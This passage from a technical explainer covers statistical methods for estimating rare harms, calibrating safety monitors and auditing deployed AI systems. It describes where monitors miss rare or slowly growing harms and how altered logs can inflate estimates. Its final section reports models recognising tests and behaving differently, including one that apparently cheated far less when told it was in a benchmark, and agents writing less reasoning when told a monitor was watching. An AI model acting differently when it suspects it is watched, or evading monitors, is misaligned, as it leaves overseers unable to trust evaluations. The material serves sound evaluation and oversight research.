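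High estimates are more trustworthy than low ones. The estimator is never negative and is right on average, so it can exceed ten times the true probability in at most 10% of runs. No similar limit applies to underestimates. If the judge and the computed probabilities are correct, a single run can give good evidence that a harm is too common, but it can't show that the harm is rare enough.

### Mistakes by the judge

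In the medicine example, harmless responses have a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly marks one of them as harmful, the estimate rises by 2/1,000 = 0.002, twenty times the true probability. If it overlooks one misuse response, the estimate falls by only 0.00000002. The evaluator should therefore read the responses marked harmful in descending order of weight.

Importance sampling estimates how often the judge would mark the original model's responses as harmful, so taking more samples cannot correct a biased judge. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, a perfectly safe model will appear to have a harm rate of 0.0001. At that rate, a query that never leads to harm would have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 10,000 responses. Some of the 74% for Llama 3.1 8B could therefore be judge errors. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes,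 and add that a capable misaligned model could write harmful responses that judges fail to recognise.

### From one query to many

An estimate for one query says little about a model's behaviour after release, since rewording alone can change it by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues therefore forecast the worst case among new queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

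1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If 1% of the tested queries have a harm probability above 0.1, the chance that 100 new queries include at least one such query is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

The test used 25 rewordings of each of 309 queries. An estimate of F from 30% of these 7,725 rewordings accurately predicted the worst cases among the rest. But the split was random, so most of the "unseen" queries were new versions of questions already in the first part. The same method also estimated the harm in both parts, so any kind of harm it missed would be missing from both. Real users will also ask different questions, which changes F itself.

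An older line of work treats the prompt as random and the model's answer as fixed. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a random prompt makes a given token the model's top choice, using small models with up to four layers and tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The paper limits each method to 65,536 runs of the model and compares the estimates with reference values from about 4.3 billion random prompts.

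Two importance-sampling methods searched for prompts that made the target token more likely, then weighted the results to correct for the change in prompt distribution. Another approach fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or outputs and extrapolated to the rare event. Importance sampling was more accurate, but it usually returns zero if the search finds no prompt that produces the token. Extrapolation needs no such prompt, but it depends on assumptions such as the independence of different parts of the activations.

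Yang and colleagues report that Cao and colleagues (2026) have since made importance sampling more computationally efficient in this setting. Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches the model's activations instead of its prompts. All of this work concerns single tokens, and Wu and Hilton point out that a developer could block those.

### Models that reveal only text

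Importance weights require the original model's probabilities, and steering requires access to its internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the responses. Their method, RareTrap, turns random points in a 200-dimensional space into prompts, using the token representations of a separate model. It then works in stages:

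1. Run 1,000 prompts and score the severity of each response.
2. Keep the 100 most severe, and use their lowest score as the new threshold.
3. Make small random changes to the points behind those prompts, accepting only changes that keep the response above the threshold, until there are 1,000 again.
4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the responses reach the target severity, then multiply the shares kept at each stage by the share that reaches the target.

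If two stages each keep a tenth and 30% of the final set reaches the target, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003. Eshra and colleagues applied this method to very long and highly repetitive responses. They used 3,700 evaluations to estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, would write at least 20,000 tokens for about 1 in 3,000 of their prompts.

We can learn little about ordinary use from the figure, because the prompts are strings of tokens that few users would type. In the Claude Sonnet 4.6 test, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts. Changing the model that generates the prompts lowered one Nemotron model's estimated rate of overlong responses from 0.545 to 0.0093. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with ordinary sampling in four cases and found good agreement, but they make no claim about its accuracy at much lower probabilities.

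RareTrap could also miss harms that appear abruptly. Response length increases gradually, so the early stages can lead towards the target. But an agent that deletes a database in response to one prompt may show no sign of this in its responses to similar prompts. If those responses score low, the method discards the similar prompts in the first stage, and the later stages search elsewhere.

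## Monitoring and auditing a deployed system

After release, the developer has plenty of real traffic but few labels for it. Importance weights can help the developer apply earlier test results to that traffic and detect changes in use. They can also help set the alarm threshold for a monitor, a model that scores each conversation for signs of harm, and estimate how much harm the monitor misses.

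### Matching a test set to real use

Safety test sets usually contain a much larger share of hard cases than real traffic. Suppose one has 100 routine prompts, 200 sensitive ones and 700 hazardous ones, with the same harm rates as before (1%, 5% and 50%). The model gives harmful responses to about 36% of the test prompts. To estimate the rate for the post-release mix of 50%, 30% and 20%, the developer weights the three kinds by 5, 1.5 and 0.29, which lowers the estimate to 12%.

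The weighted estimate here has a standard error of 0.008, compared with 0.010 for 1,000 random requests from real traffic, because the test concentrates on the prompts whose outcomes vary most. The effective sample size (ESS) is only 333, which understates the estimate's precision in this case.

The estimate assumes that test prompts resemble real ones of the same kind, and that the model behaves the same way in testing as in deployment. If the hazardous test prompts are unusually difficult, and real ones lead to harm only 20% of the time, the true rate is 0.06, but the weighted estimate is still 0.12. Labelling a few dozen real hazardous requests would reveal the difference.

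*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes publishing deployment-weighted benchmark scores for a few standard settings alongside the usual average. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) uses weights to predict a model's score on a new coding benchmark from its results on an old one. The method fits a separate density model to each set of prompts and divides one density by the other, an approach Sugiyama and colleagues advised against.

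The mix matters even more when the system under test is a detector. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tests how well language models detect money laundering, using a reduced test set that keeps every illicit case but only some of the legitimate ones. The best model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 50.6% on the reduced set. Only 0.12% of cases in the full data are illicit, and after weighting to that rate, the highest F1 was 0.2525%, compared with 0.2460% for flagging every case. Weighting also changed which model ranked first.

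A developer with access to recent traffic can avoid importance weighting by replaying real conversations and letting the new model write the next response. OpenAI did this with about 1.3 million conversations from several GPT-5-series models and tracked 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the new rate with less error than the previous model's rate did in 8 of 11 comparisons. The hardest part was simulating tool results realistically. Replay depends on people continuing to ask for the same things.

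Outside evaluators have no such traffic. OpenAI's follow-up, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examines whether these evaluators could use WildChat, a public collection of conversations, instead. Weights could correct for differences in topic, but only if the developer published the real mix of topics.

### Setting an alarm threshold

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. The developer collects a calibration set of n harmless conversations and picks the threshold so that a new harmless conversation will score above it with probability at most α. For α = 5% and n = 1,000, the threshold is the 951st lowest score. The guarantee needs no assumptions about the monitor, but the calibration conversations and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. *ConformalGuard* (2026) applies this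 method to language models that classify emails, where a false-positive rate of 1% can send 500 legitimate emails a day to analysts. The paper does not claim that the method works under arbitrary distribution shift.

Suppose 90% of the calibration conversations are ordinary and 10% are about computer security, but after release the harmless traffic is split evenly between the two. The table shows how many harmless conversations would set off the alarm.

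| Threshold | Ordinary | Security | Old mix | New mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3% | 23% | 5% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 9% | 1.8% | 5% |

A threshold of 0.7 was right for the old mix but gives 13% false alarms in the new one. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to correct it with importance weights:

1. Compute the weight w(x_i) of each calibration conversation, here 0.56 for ordinary ones and 5 for security ones.
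2. For a new conversation x, give each calibration score the share w(x_i)/(Σ w(x_j) + w(x)).
3. Give the remaining share, w(x)/(Σ w(x_j) + w(x)), to an imaginary score of infinity, which stands for the new conversation's unknown score.
4. Starting from the lowest score, add up the shares until they reach 1 − α. The score at that point is the threshold for x.

This gives a threshold of about 0.9. For any sample size, a new harmless conversation exceeds its threshold with probability at most α if the shift is a covariate shift, the calibration data cover the target, and the weights are correct up to a constant factor. *KMM-CP* (2026) stresses that the guarantee is exact when the ratio is known.

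The guarantee also holds only on average. In the example, the 5% is the average of 1% for ordinary conversations and 9% for security ones. The guarantee averages over possible calibration sets too, so results with the set actually drawn may be worse. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that a stricter level can give a guarantee that holds with high probability for the set actually drawn.

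The third step can disable the alarm. If the new conversation's own share exceeds α, which happens when its weight is above roughly αn, the other shares never reach 1 − α and the threshold is infinite. With 1,000 calibration conversations and α = 5%, this affects only weights above about 50. But a busy service may need α = 0.1%, which would affect any weight above about 1. The monitor would then never raise an alarm on a security conversation, harmful or not, and the false-alarm guarantee would still hold. Avoiding this would take about 5,000 calibration conversations. Alternatively, the developer can calibrate on harmful conversations to limit missed harm. When the weight is too large, that version always raises an alarm, which is burdensome but easy to notice.

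Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for 90% of the prediction intervals to contain the true value. After an artificial shift, ordinary conformal prediction achieved 82.2% coverage. Coverage was 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by a classifier. It varied more from trial to trial than without a shift, by about as much as expected from the lower effective sample size (ESS). The ratio was easy to estimate because there were five features and logistic regression could represent it exactly.

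The method is harder to apply to safety monitors. Leong (2026) tried a version of it on four classifiers in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, using their internal representations (768 to 4,096 dimensions) as features. For three of them, the ratio estimator separated the old prompts from the new ones perfectly, so it gave every calibration prompt a weight near zero, which a lower limit raised to 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, the correction did almost nothing, yet the ESS was 300 out of 300, the highest possible value. The only sign of trouble was that the average weight was 0.1 instead of near 1.

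Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions fixed this for two of the classifiers. On a set of jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The ESS got worse as the corrections improved, falling to 20 and 85 respectively. These gains may not carry over to real traffic, because every calibration prompt was harmless and every new one was harmful, which is not a covariate shift. Leong also ran the estimator on two random subsets of the same data for a third classifier. The estimator was 94% accurate on the data used to fit it and no better than chance on the rest, so a held-out test would have caught the overfitting.

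If correct labels arrive soon after each decision, the developer can adjust the threshold continuously. A common rule is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. An error makes the next threshold more cautious. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, show that the long-run error rate then stays close to α whatever the weights are. With α = 5%, γ = 0.01 and 10,000 decisions, it must lie within one percentage point of 5%, even if the weights are random numbers. A correct error rate is therefore no evidence of correct weights.

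Better weights could still prevent bad stretches that the average hides. But in tests on simulated streams and the outputs of small language models, Opoku and Banahene found that weighting past prompts by similarity was not consistently better than using the most recent ones. In safety monitoring, labels rarely arrive quickly anyway.

### Comparing windows of traffic

A developer can detect a change in traffic by comparing a recent window of conversations with a reference window. If nothing has changed, the density ratio between them is 1 everywhere, and a classifier trained to tell them apart will do no better than chance on held-out conversations. If it does better, the average log-ratio over the recent window estimates the KL divergence between the two windows. The conversations with the largest ratios show what is new, so they are worth reading first.

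Leong used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, a simpler comparison based only on the monitor's scores. It is the largest gap between the two windows' cumulative score distributions. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, most of them harmful. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the detector raised an alarm after the change and no alarm on a matching stream without the change. With a window of 100 prompts, it detected the change after about 40 prompts on average. Every failure was a false alarm. But few real changes are as abrupt as a switch from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones.

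A monitor that checks traffic in windows can easily miss a small share of harmful conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, about 90% of 100-conversation windows contain none. In a simulation by Leong, harmful prompts had to make up 20% of the traffic before the KS detector found them in at least 80% of runs. A cumulative sum, which adds up small excesses over time, detected a share of 4%, but it needed about 930 prompts, and 4% is still 40 times the rate of one in 1,000.

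Slow changes can also go undetected. Suppose the hazardous share rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, from 1% to 20% over 190 days, and the developer compares each day's 1,000 conversations with the previous day's. The expected difference is one hazardous conversation, but chance alone typically produces a difference of four or more. If the developer compared each day with the first day instead, the change would stand out after about 20 days, when the expected number of hazardous conversations would have risen from 10 to 30.

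A fixed reference can cause false alarms, because harmless changes also accumulate. When Leong drew the harmless traffic from five sources instead of one, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Developers who learn to ignore false alarms will also ignore real ones, so they need to set the detector's threshold using traffic as varied as the deployed system receives.

Comparing inputs cannot detect a change in the outcomes that those inputs lead to, as can happen when more skilful users arrive. Detecting such a change requires labels on recent conversations.

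### Reviewing a sample of traffic

Audits provide those labels. Reviewers are more likely to check some conversations than others, so the auditor uses the Horvitz-Thompson method, which weights each reviewed conversation by the inverse of its chance of review. If y_i is 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the conversation's chance of review, the estimated number of harmful conversations is the sum of y_i/π_i over the reviewed ones.

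Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of a million conversations. Reviewers read all the flagged conversations and a random 0.1% of the rest, which is 999 conversations, each with a weight of 1,000. They find 400 harmful conversations among the flagged ones. Another 500 harmful conversations are unflagged, so the true total is 900.

The chance that the sample contains none of the 500 is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. In that case the estimate is 400 harmful conversations, with an estimated variance of zero because the variance formula also adds up only harmful cases. Otherwise the estimate is at least 1,400, because each unflagged harmful case in the sample adds 1,000. The estimate averages out to the true count of 900, but any single audit is off by at least 500, and the true standard error is about 707. The weights add up to exactly a million and the ESS is about 1,000 out of 1,999 reviews, so neither check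 reveals the problem.

An honest report would also give an upper limit. By the same reasoning as for missing categories, if n random cases contain no harm, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence (the "rule of three"). Here the limit is 3/999, or about 0.3%, so the 999,000 unflagged conversations could include up to about 3,000 harmful ones, more than seven times the number the audit found.

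The same 1,999 reviews can achieve more. Reading all the flagged conversations may be necessary to act on them, but a sample of 200 is enough to estimate the number of harmful ones to within about 31. The auditor can also use the monitor's scores. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations contain 400 of the 500 missed cases.

| Reviews | Chance of finding no unflagged harm | Standard error of the total | Upper limit if a random sample finds none |
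|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flagged, 999 unflagged | 61% | 707 | 3,000 for all unflagged |
| 200 flagged, 1,799 unflagged | 41% | 527 | 1,700 for all unflagged |
| 200 flagged, 800 high-scoring unflagged, 999 others | Almost 0% | 323 | 3,000 for the others |

The third plan finds about 32 unflagged harmful conversations, each with a weight of 12.5, and halves the standard error. If the scores are useless, its standard error is about 700, no worse than the original plan's. But it cannot tighten the limit on low-scoring conversations. A developer who mainly wants to rule out a large number of hidden harmful conversations should prefer the second plan, or combine several days. Over five similar days, the original plan's chance of finding nothing falls to 8%.

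Pinterest has used a similar design every day for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. An item with C views and a risk score s has a chance of selection proportional to

C · (s^γ + ε).

The small constant ε gives every viewed item some chance of review, so the support condition holds even where the score is close to zero. A language model then labels the sampled items. With γ = 1, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

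Relying too heavily on the score widens the confidence interval. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15% but cut the ESS to 8% of the sample, and at γ = 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. Violations with low scores had become so unlikely to be selected that the few in the sample had very large weights. When the researchers instead made the score less accurate, the interval widened by up to 63% but the ESS hardly changed. The number of violations found fell by more than half, which is why Pinterest tracks that number as well.

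The labels need as much attention as the weights. If a labeller finds a share r of true violations and wrongly flags a share f of harmless items, the measured rate is rθ + f(1 − θ), where θ is the true rate. Dobi and colleagues point out that when θ and f are both 0.1%, about half of all apparent violations are false. In the audit of a million conversations, a judge with that false-positive rate would wrongly label about one of the 999 unflagged conversations a violation, which would add 1,000 to the estimate. An auditor who knows r and f can correct the bias by solving the formula for θ, but knowing them requires human review of a random part of the same sample.

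*Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test for models that call tools, shows how much the weights matter in such a review. A judge model classified 94.8% of 16,822 responses as harmful. One person checked 83 Portuguese responses, chosen to include similar numbers from each of the judge's categories, and found 40 harmful, or 48%. Weighting each category by its share of all responses raised the estimate to 82.5%, with a 95% interval from 69% to 93%. The interval does not account for any bias in the single reviewer's judgments.

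### Choosing extra tests for an agent

Where the logs have gaps, an auditor can run new tests, or probes, to fill them. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, propose a method for choosing them, Flow-Constrained Audit Design (CAD). It applies to agents that move between states by taking actions. Let d(s, a) be the share of time that the new agent spends taking action a in state s, and q(s, a) the corresponding share in the logs and probes combined. CAD chooses the probes that minimise

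Σ d(s, a)²/q(s, a),

which is the second moment of the weights, or 1 + χ².

For example, suppose 900 logged runs match the new agent's except that they lack a kind of step that takes up 20% of the new agent's time. If 100 probes simply run the new agent, that step makes up 2% of the combined data, and the criterion is 0.2²/0.02 + 0.8²/0.98 = 2.65. If the probes could consist only of the missing step, the criterion would be 0.2²/0.1 + 0.8²/0.9 = 1.11, and the approximate ESS would rise from 377 to 900.

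Real probes can't start in the middle of a task, so CAD considers only patterns of visits that an agent could produce from the usual starting points. It doesn't know in advance where actions lead, and therefore works in rounds, usually three:

1. Estimate from all the data so far how actions change the state, and use this to predict which states the new agent will visit.
2. Find the feasible pattern of probes that minimises the criterion.
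3. Run those probes, add them to the data and repeat.

At the end, CAD averages the rewards from every step in the logs and probes, weighting each step by d/q. The table shows the root mean squared error of the estimated total reward, averaged over 30 to 50 repetitions. Random probes use actions chosen partly or wholly at random.

| Task, logged runs + probes | Logs only | Random probes | New agent as probe | CAD |
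|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid maze, 100 + 5 | 2.97 | 2.91 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Grid maze, 100 + 100 | 2.97 | 1.57 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Lunar lander game, 1,000 + 50 | 11.0 | 12.7 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Simulated driving, 1,000 + 50 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Simulated driving, 1,000 + 200 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The true reward in the maze was 3.02, so the logs alone were almost useless, and five well-chosen probes removed about 90% of the error. In the driving task, the logs came from human drivers in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and the new agent was a trained driving policy. With 1,000 logged runs, CAD's advantage over just running the new agent was largest at 50 probes and almost gone at 200. With 500 logged runs and 100 probes, running the new agent did slightly better (0.016 against CAD's 0.017). In the lander game, CAD was still clearly ahead at 200 probes.

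These comparisons combine every set of probes with the logs, so they don't show whether a plain average over the new agent's own runs, which needs no weights or model of the environment, would do as well. CAD should be most useful when each test is expensive and a manageable number of states can describe the agent's situation. For the driving task, Li and colleagues grouped states into 40 clusters and actions into 25. For a language-model agent, CAD would need the same kind of conversation summary that stationary-distribution ratios need.

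The criterion also favours common behaviour. If an action takes up 0.01% of the new agent's time and the logs contain it a tenth as often, it adds only 0.001 to the sum, so CAD will assign it almost no probes. That is sensible for estimating average reward, but the action could be deleting a customer's database. Li and colleagues leave the design of probes for the worst outcomes to future work.

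## When a model or an attacker can influence the weights

An importance-weighted estimate is right on average for a policy the developer fixed before looking at the data. That guarantee fails if the developer picks a policy because its estimate is high, someone alters the records, or the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In all three cases, the effective sample size (ESS) and the average weight can look normal.

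### Choosing the policy with the highest estimate

If the estimate V̂(π) is unbiased for every candidate policy π, then

E[max V̂(π)] ≥ max V(π).

The winning estimate is therefore too high on average, and the excess tends to grow with the number of candidates and the noise in their estimates. This error most favors the candidates whose estimates are noisiest.

Suppose a developer uses one log to compare 100 policies. Fifty stay close to the old policy, and each has a true helpfulness rate of 0.50, estimated with a standard error of 0.01. The other fifty differ more, so their weights are larger, and each has a true rate of 0.45, estimated with a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest estimate will be about 0.52 in the better group and 0.56 in the worse one. A developer who picks the policy with the highest estimate will choose one from the worse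 group about 98% of the time, and its estimate will be about 0.11 too high. In practice, similar policies share much of their error, which makes the effect smaller.

Training a policy on logged data is the same kind of selection among far more candidates. It can exploit estimation errors, much as training against a reward model exploits that model's errors.

### Propensity overfitting

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, found that a policy can also improve its score just by changing how often it chooses the logged actions. They call this propensity overfitting. The following example is adapted from theirs.

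An assistant answers each prompt with one of ten templates. The best template for a prompt earns a reward of −1, and the other nine earn −2. The old policy chose templates at random. If a new policy always picks the same template for a given prompt, each logged answer gets a weight of 10 when it matches the new policy's choice and zero when it doesn't. The log contains 100 different prompts, and the old policy happened to choose the best template for ten of them.

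| New policy | True average reward | Plain estimate | Self-normalised estimate | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the best template | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1 |
| Repeats every logged choice | −1.9 | −19 | −1.9 | 10 |
| Avoids every logged choice | −1.9 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Repeats the ten best choices, avoids the other 90 | −1.9 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1 |

The last three policies choose at random for prompts outside the log, which make up nearly all future traffic.

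The plain estimate ranks the policy that avoids the logged actions first, with a score of 0 that no policy could earn. Adding 3 to every reward makes all rewards positive, and the estimate then favors the policy that repeats the logged actions, giving it a score of 11 even though the highest possible reward is 2. Swaminathan and Joachims report propensity overfitting in every dataset they examined.

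Self-normalisation keeps the estimate within the range of observed rewards, and adding a constant to the rewards no longer changes the ranking of policies. In tests on several classification problems, training with the self-normalised estimate consistently beat training with the plain one. But a policy can still avoid nearly all of the logged choices. If it agrees with the log on only one prompt, where the logged choice was the best, its self-normalised estimate is −1.0. The average weight of 0.1 reveals the problem, so the developer still has to check the average weight before dividing by it.

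An alternative is to subtract a baseline b from the rewards and add it back afterwards:

(1/n) Σ w_i (r_i − b) + b.

When b is the average logged reward, −1.9, the corrected estimate is −1.9 for both the policy that repeats the log and the one that avoids it. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) favours this kind of correction over self-normalisation.

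Neither correction helps with the policy in the last row of the table. It agrees with the log on the same ten prompts as the best policy, so the two have identical weights and rewards throughout the log. Every estimate and diagnostic computed from that log is therefore the same for both. This is ordinary overfitting, and only other data or a limit on which policies the developer considers can prevent it.

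### Pessimism and separate data

Pessimistic selection chooses the policy with the highest lower limit instead of the highest estimate. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) introduced a version for training on logs that maximises

V̂(π) − λ · (standard error of V̂(π)).

With λ = 2, the developer comparing 100 policies would pick one from the worse group only about 6% of the time. But the rule favours policies close to the old one. A new policy with a true rate of 0.55 and a standard error of 0.05 would usually lose to the policies at 0.50, even though it is better.

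The penalty is also usually computed from the same weighted data. The policy that avoids every logged template has 100 weighted rewards of zero, so its estimated standard error is zero, and its penalty is too. Swaminathan and Joachims note that propensity overfitting also affects the variance estimate, especially when rewards are negative.

Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, found that the usual limits, which assume normally distributed errors, contain the true value too rarely in small samples. Their correction replaces the sample size N in the variance formulas with

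1 + N · (ESS − 1)/ESS.

In simulations, this cut the sample size needed for reliable intervals by a factor of up to 60. The method was used to decide how a recommender system should balance clicks, shares and other signals, and it beat the alternatives in live tests on two platforms with over 160 million monthly users each. But the correction matters only when the effective sample size (ESS) is very low. It widens an interval by about 11% at an ESS of 10, but would widen it by only about 1% at an ESS of 51, the value for the pilot log of 100 requests that happened to contain no hazardous ones.

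Bounds that hold for all candidates at once do not have this weakness, but they can be too loose to use. In the template example, a policy can make any of ten choices on each of 100 prompts, which gives 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. The bound behind Counterfactual Risk Minimization then allows an error of more than 350 on a loss that lies between −1 and 0.

With very many actions, a more careful estimate may help training less than an objective that is easier to optimise. Aouali found that the difficulty of optimising the weighted objective became the main obstacle, and that simpler objectives based on a weighted log-likelihood consistently did better on datasets with up to a million actions.

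The safest estimate of the winner's value comes from data that was not used to choose it. *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (2018) used advertising logs from 20 to 26 April 2018 to choose the best advertisements and logs from 27 to 29 April to estimate their click rate. A second log of 100 prompts would likewise expose the last policy in the table, with a self-normalised estimate of about −1.9, give or take 0.1. This leaves the developer with less data for choosing a policy, and the second log works only once. If ten teams test their policies on it and the developer picks the best result, that result is again too high.

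### Altered records

A favourable estimate can get a policy approved, which gives some people a reason to tamper with the data. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who knows the data, the policy and the estimator, and can slightly change the recorded states in a limited share of the steps. They tested the attack on simulated cancer and HIV treatment and on three simple control tasks. Changing 3–5% of the recorded states moved the estimated value of the best policy by more than 340% in the HIV task and 100% in the Mountain Car control task.

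The next table shows how far the estimates moved, in per cent, when the attack targeted each estimator in turn. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Task | Direct method | Per-decision weights | Self-normalised weights | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.9–1.0 | 9–11 | 0.7 | 3–4 |
| HIV | 343–441 | 1–2 | 0–0.1 | 140–893 |
| Grid world | 95–98 | 97–98 | 0 | 26–27 |
| Cartpole | 0 | 4–41 billion | 0–0.1 | 0 |
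| Mountain Car | 0.1 | 98–100 | 100 | 0 |

The paper gives the altered share for these runs as 1.0, which on its usual scale would mean that every step was altered. The table is therefore better evidence of which estimators are fragile than of how few changes it takes to shift their estimates.

Self-normalised weights protected the estimate in four of the five tasks, but not in Mountain Car. Lobo and colleagues suggest that dividing by the total weight limits the influence of any single record. In every task, at least one estimator's result changed by less than 1%. A developer who runs several estimators might therefore notice that their results disagree, but not know which to believe.

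The estimators were vulnerable partly because they learned the old policy's propensities from the same data. Suppose altered states lower the estimated propensity of the logged action from 0.95 to 0.5 at each of 20 steps. That run's weight then rises by a factor of 1.9²⁰, or about 376,000. Recording the true propensities when the old policy acts, and storing them where nobody can edit them, prevents the weights from being inflated this way.

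Random changes of the same size had little effect. A developer therefore can't test whether an estimate withstands deliberate changes by adding random noise to the log. The experiments used small tasks and linear models, so the percentages probably don't apply to language models.

Outcomes are as vulnerable to tampering as propensities. In the pilot log of 1,000 requests, about five hazardous requests ended in harm, each with a weight of 20. If someone relabels those five as harmless, the estimated harm rate falls from 0.12 to 0.02. This changes only 0.5% of the records, and it leaves the ESS and the average weight the same because neither depends on outcomes. The developer can report in advance how large such an error could be. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and up to m of them may be false, the plain estimate can be wrong by at most the sum of the m largest weights divided by n, which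 is 5 × 20/1,000 = 0.10 here. Clipping the weights at 5 reduces this bound to 0.025 but adds a bias of −0.075.

Statistics designed to resist tampering work poorly when rare records carry large weights. A common method splits the data into blocks, estimates each block separately and takes the median, so that a few false records can spoil only a few blocks. With 11 blocks of about 91 requests, roughly 63% of the blocks would contain no harmful hazardous request. Even without tampering, the median would typically be about 0.04, a third of the true rate, because the method discounts the few records that dominate the estimate, whether they are false or genuine.

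A related defence for training fits separate policies to separate parts of the data and lets them vote. *COPA* (2022) certifies policies learned from logs against poisoning, but the guarantee covers the policy's behaviour and does not extend to estimates of its value. According to the paper, designing an attack on logged data that works against any learning algorithm is an open problem.

The most practical way to protect a weighted estimate is to trace the records with the largest weights to their source and relabel them. The pilot has only ten hazardous requests, so this takes little time. It would expose false labels, though not necessarily requests that someone sent to distort the log.

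### A model that recognises a test

Weighting a test set to match real traffic assumes that the model behaves the same way on the same kind of input in both settings. Suppose it responds harmfully to 20% of hazardous test prompts but 50% of real ones, and behaves the same in both settings on routine and sensitive requests. The weighted estimate for the post-release mix is 0.005 + 0.015 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.06, while the true rate is 0.12. Changing the weights cannot fix this, because the test contains no record of what the model does when it treats the situation as real.

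A language model can react only to its input, so it can behave differently in testing and in real use only if something in the input distinguishes them, such as an artificial file name or an unusually tidy task. An evaluator who leaves these cues out of x breaks the assumption that P(y|x) = Q(y|x). Including them restores that assumption but violates coverage, because the cues of real use never appear in the test.

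Estimating the weights has the same problem. The classifier method learns the ratio by distinguishing test prompts from real ones, and a capable model could distinguish them using the same features. The weights are useless if the classifier separates the two perfectly, and even if it does no better than chance, the model may still detect a difference that the classifier missed. The classifier is more useful for finding unrealistic features that the evaluator can remove from the test.

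Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes its pre-release testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of episodes in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The technical report behind them, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

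A model can consider the possibility without acting differently because of it. To measure an effect, a researcher has to change what the model believes and compare its behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this by adding a line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, and chose this change to the prompt because it had been the most telling one in earlier work, so other changes may have less effect. 凤凰网科技 also reports that OpenAI found its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching.

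Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts received a score meaning that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. Without that information, the range of possible harm rates is wide. If an audit found harm in 2% of transcripts, and awareness shaped a choice in 43%, the rate on the same tasks without awareness could in principle be as high as 45%.

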